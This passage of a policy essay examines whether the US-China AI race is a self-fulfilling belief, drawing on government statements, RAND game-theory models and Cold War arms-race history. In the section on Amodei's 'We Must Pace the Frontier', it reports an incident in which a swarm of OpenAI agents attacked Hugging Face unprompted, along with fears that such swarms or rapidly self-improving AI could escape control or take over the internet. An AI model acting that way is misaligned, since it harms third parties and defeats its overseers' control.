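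Some of the most influential believers in the race had no product to sell. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called in 2021 for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded the think tanks RAND and CSET and helped pay for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Several people from these circles advised President Biden. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Liu writes, three ideas became popular among policymakers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China.

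Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings on AI oversight, where the participants overwhelmingly represented technology companies. They presented rivalry between nations as natural, and senators adopted this view. In 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its AI plans, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same thinking in the major AI companies' replies. Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, according to Liu. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, had already described the race as turning from an occasional talking point into an institutional position, which the companies and their allies used to resist rules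 on competition and privacy.

### Sincere belief and useful belief

Liu allows that some people who promote the idea of an AI race are "true believers with legitimate concerns", while others want contracts, lighter regulation or investment returns. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) was less careful and came close to calling the race a lobbyists' invention, describing it as "more a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds" than a real conflict.

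A belief can be sincere and also benefit the person who holds it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival" was at stake in the race to AGI. He then started a hedge fund that Liu reports now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a motive for wanting others to share his fears, but he probably believes his own forecast, since he is betting on it.

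A better test is what people will give up for the belief. A company that mentions China only when a regulation would cost it money hasn't shown what it thinks. Amodei's conduct is harder to explain as convenience, because he has warned about Chinese AI for years and still, in September 2026, urged the industry, including his own company, to slow down. A sceptic could reply that a slowdown that preserved everyone's place would suit a company near the front, but someone interested only in sales would be more likely to ask for lighter regulation.

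Belief in the story can also become more sincere as it spreads. A lobbyist who half believes it may fully convince a senator, whose fear is then sincere even if he has only heard the case from people with an interest in it. Sincerity matters to the plea of duress, because someone who never believed in the threat cannot claim to have acted under it. But it has little effect on the spiral, because Beijing reacts to American policy, which looks much the same from there whether fear or salesmanship produced it.

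None of this shows that the story is false. Someone who sells burglar alarms has a motive to warn about burglars, and his warnings may be true. But they are worthless as evidence, because he would give the same warnings on a street where nobody had ever been robbed. Finding out whether there are burglars requires checking the street itself. Rendall and colleagues add another reason for suspicion. Groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies have exaggerated foreign threats before, and much of the lobbying over AI comes from the technology industry, which knows more about its products than officials do.

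The critics have interests too. If there is no race, the main argument against regulating AI fails, which suits people who already wanted regulation. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The connection probably counts in her favour here, since she names the foundation among those that shaped Washington's thinking. China's government also has good reason to like the idea that Americans invented the race.

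### From an American belief to a Chinese race

If belief in an AI race is creating the race, the belief should be widespread, and Americans should have adopted it on weak evidence. It should also have changed American policy, and China should have noticed and responded by racing.

The critics show the first of these well, at least for official Washington. But officials' beliefs vary more than the slogan suggests. Biden's advisers feared that China would reach AGI first, while several of Trump's doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology. That is a contest over market share, which has no fixed end point and can be lost gradually.

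The evidence was stronger for some beliefs about China than for others. The 2017 plan was good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but no evidence that it was rushing to build superintelligence. Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project apparently did not convince the officials who looked into it. Liu also points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan, never mentions AGI. Published plans are weak evidence, however, because even a determined rival would want to sound peaceful. Her observation that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power is stronger evidence, because such a move would be harder to disguise.

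An American hawk can reply that Chinese officials also treat AI as a strategic contest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* notes that China has a plan for "military-civil fusion", meant to speed technologies such as AI from civilian developers to its armed forces. Zhang (2026) reports that China's main planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a company of Chinese origin, in the spring of 2026, and places this in a wider technological struggle. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have said they want to build it too.

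Liu answers part of this by pointing out that the same planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government may think such technologies vital without expecting their first owner to rule the world. She adds that Chinese laboratories invest a fraction of what their American counterparts do. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a company may spend little either because it isn't racing or because it can't get the money and chips to race.

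The reply also rebuts only the claim that China is racing to superintelligence. Two militaries can rush unsafe AI into service even if neither expects a decisive advantage, and an American general would not be much reassured to learn that Beijing thinks of AI as something like electricity. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves said in 2018 that race talk reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's ambitions. The word "fiction" fits the strong story well, but the United States and China are still serious military and industrial rivals.

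There is good evidence that belief in a race changed policy under Biden. His own advisers told reporters that their decisions, including restrictions on chip exports, aimed to keep China from getting ahead. Elsewhere, critics often show only that somebody used the race argument, not that it changed policy. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's AI bill would "let China take the lead on AI", but that doesn't show that any legislator changed his mind. Sacks said that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had revoked it on the day the model came out, so Sacks was defending a decision already made. In 2024 a congressional commission asked for an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but this was only a recommendation. Rendall and colleagues themselves note that the government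 has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is hard to square with a determination to race.

China has almost certainly noticed, since Washington publishes its plans and politicians repeat the slogan on television. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that anyone who decides to race prioritizes avoiding a slowdown at home and slowing competitors abroad. Competitors are likely to resent the second. A Chinese official might ignore the repeal of an American safety rule, but would find it hard not to see a ban on selling chips to China as an action against China.

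The critics' evidence is weakest on China's response. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese retaliation feed each other, and predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage in places like the Taiwan Strait. China has adjusted to the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek trained R1 on chips Nvidia had designed to comply with them, and Zhang sees DeepSeek's later V4 model as part of Beijing's push for self-sufficiency in everything from chips to software. But a country that makes its own chips because it can no longer buy them is protecting its supply. It may be no more interested in superintelligence than before, although the chips would help if it later decided to pursue it.

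The critics mostly acknowledge this gap in their wording. They write that China "may feel compelled" and that the story has "the potential" to fulfil itself. They are warning about the future, which is a more modest claim than saying that belief has already produced a race between the two countries.

The critics' best evidence is that China is not racing to superintelligence, but this also weakens their claim that belief in a race is creating one. Americans have been talking about a race since 2017, and by the critics' own account China still has not joined it. Perhaps China is harder to provoke than the spiral model suggests. The critics could answer that the strong story caught on in Washington only after 2022, and that China's five-year plan of March 2026, which promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", may be a first sign of change. But Liu reads that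 cautious phrase as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any approach, and nobody has shown that American talk led to its inclusion.

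## The case that the AI race would exist whatever anyone believed

The critics' opponents think an AI race was coming whatever Americans said about it. Some believe that the Chinese Communist Party wants AI for its own purposes and would pursue it no matter how safe it felt. Others argue that the prize is so large that even two peaceful governments would race for it.

### A rival that would press on anyway

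Aschenbrenner put the first view most starkly in his 2024 essay, quoted in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". On that view, as in Jervis's example of the hydrogen bomb, the United States cannot risk waiting for proof that China is a determined rival.

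Amodei made a similar argument that year. He wanted an "entente" of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", and he hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He still fears autocracies, but has worried more and more about speed. In January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The Decoder called an essay he published in June "Cold War logic in AI clothing", because he imagined democracies walling themselves off from autocracies with supply chains and export controls.

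By September he thought the industry was moving too fast, for two reasons given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he feared a repeat of a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

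Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law.
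3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that he divided the last step into four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei fears China, so he thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his prediction that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will take the risks that American companies are avoiding. Even if nothing went wrong, he says, those projects could then "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones controlled by AI. He therefore wants to widen the lead while slowing frontier development. To widen it, he wants export controls on chips, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's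 answers.

Amodei (2026) has since restated the limit more bluntly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is not to squander it.

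Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country can lead in models, robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in ordinary institutions, and different countries may lead in each. Drones also need minerals, factories and engineers, so the country with the best model may not have the best air force. Bauschard also finds it inconsistent that Amodei fears AI will escape human control when he writes about safety, but assumes it will obey the Chinese government when he writes about China.

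Amodei's passage also leaves open whether China is determined to race or merely cautious. It describes what China could do with a lead, which is a good reason to avoid falling behind. But a cautious rival might do the same things with a lead and still prefer that nobody raced.

### How much room a determined rival leaves

Even if China is determined to race, the United States could slow down somewhat, and Amodei's own rule allows it to use up its lead. Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts that lead at six to nine months and says that America has roughly seven times as much computing power as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at about nine to one and regards this as America's real advantage, because as AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can in effect employ more researchers. He accepts that his argument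 could weaken if China pooled its computing power or export controls failed.

The lead may also be harder to lose than it looks, because Chinese companies move faster by following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to stay out of the wind. They train on American models' answers, copy methods Americans have shown to work and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 behind without this help. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese competitors would lose roughly six months of fresh material to learn from.

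These are estimates of something nobody can measure directly, but they put figures on Casar's point that an American pause would slow China too. Even if China would race whatever Washington did, it might owe part of its speed to the leading American companies. The United States would then be creating some of the pressure on itself without having frightened Beijing.

### A prize worth racing for

On the second view, a race can arise without anyone being malicious. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, models two countries that choose simultaneously between a normal pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and it gets a payoff *A* while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries,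 the careful country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. Hurrying could also produce an AI that nobody controls or help someone make new weapons, so if either country hurries, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*.

As an invented example, suppose winning is worth 100 and coming second 20, and a careful country has a 30 per cent chance of beating one that hurries. If both are careful, each has an expected payoff of 60. A country that hurries alone wins 70 per cent of the time, which raises its expected payoff to 76 before subtracting the harm from the added danger. Hurrying is therefore worthwhile only if that harm is less than 16.

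| What the two countries do | This country's payoff if the danger costs 10 | Its payoff if the danger costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country hurries | 66 | 56 |
| Both hurry | 50 | 40 |
| Only the rival hurries | 34 | 24 |

When the cost is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by hurrying whatever the other does, and they end up with 50 each instead of the 60 each would get if both were careful. When the cost is 20, a country that trusts its rival to be careful does better by being careful too, so the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. The left-hand side is what a country gains by hurrying alone, which is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the difference in payoff between coming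 first and coming second.

In both games a country should hurry if its rival is hurrying, however great the danger. This follows from the assumption that both countries bear the full cost as soon as one of them hurries, even if the careful country wins. A country whose rival is already racing therefore adds nothing to the danger by joining in. Suppose instead that AGI is dangerous only if the country that built it hurried, and that the cost is 60. A careful country facing a hurried rival then has a 30 per cent chance of 100 and a 70 per cent chance of −40, which averages 2. If it hurries too, it averages 0. With the other figures unchanged, a country should be careful whatever its rival does once the cost exceeds about 53. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two hurried programmes were more dangerous than one.

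They also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Until then, both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. The less likely AGI is to arrive soon, the more these earnings matter. In the earlier example with a cost of 10, hurrying alone brings a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, joint caution is stable as long as it earns each country about 0.7 a year more than hurrying alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn each country 6 more. So a belief that AGI is close can turn a manageable rivalry into a race.

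Two countries can also agree to be careful until one cheats, after which both rush permanently. If AGI is far enough off, this agreement can hold as long as mutual caution leaves them better off in the meantime than mutual haste. But each must be able to detect cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so much.

Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts from a more pessimistic game. It is again a prisoner's dilemma played once, here between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when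 he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, or AI that pursues the wrong aims.

Neither RAND paper shows that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate *A*, *B* or *c*, and they conclude that the outcome depends on how the two governments perceive the rewards and risks. They also assume that AGI is certain to arrive and that both governments see the stakes in the same way. In a prisoner's dilemma, the two sides would race whatever each believed about the other's intentions, but the race would still depend on what they believed about the prize.

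### Competition for customers

Commercial competition is an older reason to race than fear of China, and it would make companies want to launch their next models before their competitors even without that fear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". He points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive wants everyone to slow down, is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. According to Abraham and colleagues, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin recently pressed its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

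This is the most secure part of the case, because it assumes only that companies want money. Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". He has long hoped to counter it with a "race to the top", in which one company shows that careful practices attract good staff and customers, and competitors then copy those practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

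But he concedes that this works best for a leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Still, a company that stays ahead to set a good example also gives its competitors a reason to hurry. If it later cites their speed as its reason for not slowing down, it is citing pressure it partly created, even if its motives were good.

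The commercial race would therefore exist without a rival state, but that does not make it unstoppable. Karpf argues that regulation shapes what markets reward, and the usual argument against regulating all the companies at once still rests on fear of China.

### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' premises that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that anyone who believes this should be afraid to race.

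The first danger is war. If American superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has good reason to stop the project before it is finished. It might spy on it, sabotage it or make a limited attack on data centres and chip factories. The racers assume that China understands the stakes, and a project that size would be almost impossible to hide. China would have no reason to interfere if it expected to win, but if China might win, racing is risky for America. Katzke and Futerman think that American advocates make matters worse, since phrases like "eternal 1991" show Beijing what losing would mean. Bauschard warns that a very large American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act.

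They then argue that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control. To give a decisive advantage, it would have to improve so quickly that other countries couldn't catch up, and people are most likely to lose control during such rapid improvement. Even if the AI stayed obedient, the few people in charge of it would gain so much power at home that democracy might not survive. They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected others to. This makes the race an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma.

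If this argument is right, the prize and the danger in the RAND model grow together. Abraham and colleagues treat them as independent, though they admit this may be wrong. In the earlier example, a loss of 20 from the danger made the game an assurance game because hurrying gained only 16. If the gap between first and second place doubled and the danger doubled with it, hurrying would gain 32 but lose 40, and as long as the two grew in proportion, a bigger prize would never make the race worthwhile.

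The argument is good, but it depends on magnitudes that Katzke and Futerman do not supply, including the probability of losing control. A government that trusted its engineers to keep control could accept their reasoning and still race. They also assume that states care mainly about survival, which leaves out the rival that Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear most, a government that wants to dominate others. Such a government might run risks that a cautious one would refuse. Their argument is therefore better at showing that two cautious states should hold back than at showing that America can trust China.

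In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before self-interest favoured a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states can each race or pause. A state can win safely, lose safely or suffer a catastrophe along with its rival. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. They assume racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

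The Leuven-led team finds four possible situations. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause (Safe Harmony). If they fear it much less, both race, most of all when they are nearly level (Preemption). In between, both may prefer a joint pause but worry that the other will cheat (Trust), or the leader may pause because its lead allows it to, while the state behind sees a chance to overtake and races (Subversion).

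A simplified example with invented payoffs shows how the choice to race depends on the stakes and the risk. Two equally capable states can each race or pause, and the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0, so if both pause, each averages 0.5. If only one races, it wins 85 per cent of the time, and the other 15 per cent ends in catastrophe. A state that expects its rival to pause will therefore pause too if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a win is good. That threshold falls to about 1.3 if the loser keeps 0.3. If the loser gets nothing but the risk of catastrophe is only 5 per cent, the threshold rises to 9.

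So the result depends heavily on the assumed risk. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The surveys support a figure in that region, but not 15 in particular. At either figure, someone who thought human extinction was a hundred times worse than victory was good would pause, provided the rival did too, while someone who saw catastrophe as a severe but recoverable setback might race.

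Since governments act on what they perceive, Roussel and colleagues also collect evidence that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. They cite open letters from scientists and a 2023 poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. But this is weak evidence of what the people who would make the decision in Washington and Beijing think. The team themselves say there currently appears to be little room for a moratorium.

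The New Indian Express reads Amodei's plan as a case of Subversion, with a careful leader and a laggard that will not stop. It argues that export controls are the wrong remedy, because this situation ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, and it complains that he writes at length about chips but hardly mentions telling Beijing about AI incidents. The criticism goes a little too far, because the size of the lead is one of the model's four variables, and a laggard with no hope of overtaking has little to gain by racing. But export controls hold the laggard back only until it gets the chips, whereas fear of catastrophe would hold it back even then.

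### The untested belief in a decisive advantage

Both views depend on the belief that AI will give its first owner a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say this would require superintelligence to bring a sudden leap in military power, since otherwise other countries could keep pace, and to stop a nuclear-armed victim from retaliating. They assume both conditions for the sake of argument, and Aschenbrenner forecasts them, but nobody has observed them because superintelligence does not exist.

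The evidence so far points the other way. Chinese companies with a seventh or a ninth of America's computing power are only months behind, largely because copying is easier than leading. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility, a second-mover advantage, and say it would change the game. Believers can reply that the leap has not started yet. If AI speeds up AI research as much as Amodei expects, followers may soon be unable to keep up by copying.

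The case for a decisive advantage will be stronger if the gap between the leading American and Chinese models widens from months to years as AI does more of the research, and weaker if the gap stays at six or seven months. But it can be fully tested only if somebody wins such an advantage.

The belief is therefore untested, but so is the opposite belief that AI will be an ordinary industry. Politicians still speak as if the question were settled. Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. The New Indian Express observes that such remarks amount to setting the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model to its maximum, the value that leaves the least room for agreement.

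### What follows if the race was coming anyway

If China is determined to race, the threat that American leaders cite is real, and they did not create it. Even if they had never published an AI Action Plan or restricted chip exports, they would face much the same rival, apart from whatever speed it gains by following American companies. If the size of the prize drives the race, the pressure is also real, though closer to necessity than to duress.

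Racing may still be wrong even if it is a government's best option, because it can impose a risk on others that the government has no right to impose. In the RAND example, each country loses 10 points when both hurry, but the model includes only the two racers. People in every other country would share the danger and have no chance of coming first.

A prisoner's dilemma also excuses less than people who invoke it tend to assume. A government in one has a reason to race as long as it has no enforceable agreement with its rival, but no reason to refuse such an agreement, since both sides would do better under it than in a race. A leader who says the other side would cheat has a good argument for insisting on inspectors, but a poor one for declining to negotiate.

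## What earlier arms races show about fear as a cause

Outsiders cannot read what China's leaders say to one another about AI. For several older rivalries, though, captured laboratories, satellite photographs, defectors and retired officials have since revealed enough to compare what one side feared with what the other was doing. The comparison with AI has limits. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports the common objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, while AI has uses across the whole economy. That difference matters more for drafting a treaty than for understanding how frightened officials handle evidence about a rival.

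### The German atomic bomb

Allied scientists had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. According to The New York Review of Books, experiments in Germany in December 1938 led to the discovery of nuclear fission, and several of the physicists who raised the alarm in Britain and America were refugees from Europe. The fear peaked in the middle of 1942, according to Restricted Data, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work. He correctly assumed that German scientists understood the possibilities as well as his own colleagues did, but wrongly concluded that they were building a bomb.

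In 1942 the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort that they could hardly manage during the war. They continued modest research into reactors and thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed. The Americans moved from research to production at almost the same time as the Germans gave up the idea. According to Bernstein and Cassidy, the leading German scientists, whom the Allies interned at the end of the war, believed they were far ahead until they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima.

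The fear of a German bomb did not come true in the way Merton described, because Germany never sped up its own program in response. A spiral can only start if the rival knows there is something to react to, but the Manhattan Project was secret, and the German scientists thought they were winning.

The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. British intelligence, which had a spy in Germany and could easily follow the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into German laboratories, reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Full confirmation came in the spring of 1945.

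Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project on Christmas Eve 1944. He had joined to stop Hitler from being the only one with a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he says the slowness of the American work had reassured him, since the Germans could hardly have been quicker. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. Fear of Germany had started the project, but by 1944 the work could continue without it. Germany had been the main motive for many of the other scientists too, and when Rotblat asked them why they stayed, they most often said they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

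The Manhattan Project did help to start a race, but with the Soviet Union rather than Germany. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Soviet spies were already inside the project. Stalin had started a small atomic programme during the war, turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima, and had a bomb by August 1949. He would probably have wanted one anyway, so the American bomb better explains why he hurried than why he wanted a bomb. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. One of the works that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The commission that called in 2024 for an AGI "Manhattan Project"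 therefore chose an awkward precedent, since the original was a race against Germany, which had dropped out, and it led the Soviet Union to speed up its own programme.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Americans realised that the same rockets could carry warheads to their cities. Early in 1960 American intelligence expected the Soviets to have between 140 and 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, and within weeks of taking office he asked Congress for more missiles. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and historians now usually put the true number at about four. The build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054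 intercontinental missiles.

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought this familiar story misleading. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he points out that in the same years Americans greatly underestimated how many shorter-range missiles the Soviets would aim at Europe. By his estimate, the two errors roughly cancelled out for 1963. Americans were right that the Soviet Union was arming heavily but wrong about the particular weapon, because they had looked for a force built to attack America while the Soviets were arming against nearer enemies. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes this difference to each country's history. Americans dreaded a "nuclear Pearl Harbor", while the Kremlin, remembering the German invasion of 1941, dreaded a rebuilt German army with nuclear artillery.

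The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also tried to convince the world he had missiles that he did not have. The Americans believed him and outbuilt him. A weak state that exaggerates its strength to deter a rival can end up facing a stronger one, and it is then under pressure that it created itself.

Some evidence suggests that the American build-up caused the Soviet one. The timing fits the spiral model, since the Soviet Union had only about 200 intercontinental missiles in 1964 and 1965, when the American programme was well advanced, and 570 by mid-1967. Soviet testimony also supports it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, quotes a study based on interviews with Soviet planners and analysts between 1990 and 1993. It found that competition with the United States largely drove Soviet advances in military technology, which were "reactive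 and imitative in most instances". Men who had served a defeated government had a motive to say that they had only responded, but the study also reported much that reflected badly on them. A senior analyst said that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, left threat assessment and procurement to the military despite serious conflicts of interest, and the study called the result "mindless".

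But the Soviet Union kept building after it drew level, and overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles while the American number stood still. An advocate of deterrence would attribute this to ambition. A spiral theorist could reply that the Americans still had more strategic warheads in total and forces better able to survive an attack, so Soviet leaders may have felt behind long after they took the lead in missiles. The American build-up probably explains a good part of the Soviet one, but nobody has shown how much.

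### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States once came close to running Merton's test, in which one side holds back to see what the other does. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American programme for offensive biological weapons, and over the next few years his government destroyed the stockpiles and converted the facilities. But in testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) dates the Soviet leadership's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971. The two superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons in April 1972, and the Soviet programme violated it from the day it took effect in 1975.

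Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Zilinskas reports that scientists in secret Soviet laboratories had to attend briefings at which the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that they must do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited a former American weapons centre that was to become a cancer laboratory, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials suspected that Washington had moved the work into universities and private companies. However, the heads of the intelligence services probably had better information, and the relevant Soviet files remain closed, so any account of what the top leaders believed is partly guesswork.

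American agencies had fed this suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet scientists about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, and without telling the rest of the government, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret offensive programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, months before Moscow approved its expansion. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asks whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

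Leitenberg calls the deception scheme "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it did not affect the decision. He adds that Soviet documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, though that is weak evidence about a choice made fifteen years earlier. A book he wrote with Zilinskas gives a slightly different account. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises it as saying that the deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief, and that this belief gave the programme impetus. Both accounts could be right, because the deception could have strengthened the belief without changing the decision.

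Much of the push for the new programme came from inside the Soviet Union. Stalin and Khrushchev had banned the teaching of genetics for years, and Soviet biology lagged far behind the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the party leadership, wanted money for genetic engineering and seems to have decided that only the military would pay. Zilinskas repeats a remark, possibly apocryphal, that nobody at the Central Committee would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Ovchinnikov's ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to fight colleagues who thought germ weapons useless now that the country had so many nuclear ones.

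Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have helped Smirnov's opponents, because the Americans had concluded that these weapons lacked military value. If so, American restraint had some influence in Moscow, and the story of secret American work was useful because it cancelled that influence. The generals who heard the story would have found it hard to dispute.

Other facts suggest that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead without any fear of America. Its programme dated from 1928, when no other country had one. Its finished weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China. Leonid Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that better relations with the West would give the Soviet Union time for military programmes "designed to gain the upper hand". Of these cases, this one counts most against Casar's hope that American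 limits would persuade a rival. But Nixon's risk was limited, because the United States still had its nuclear weapons and a cheating rival gained little over it. People who believe AI could give one side a decisive advantage think they have no such protection.

### Rivals who armed regardless, and rivals who were underestimated

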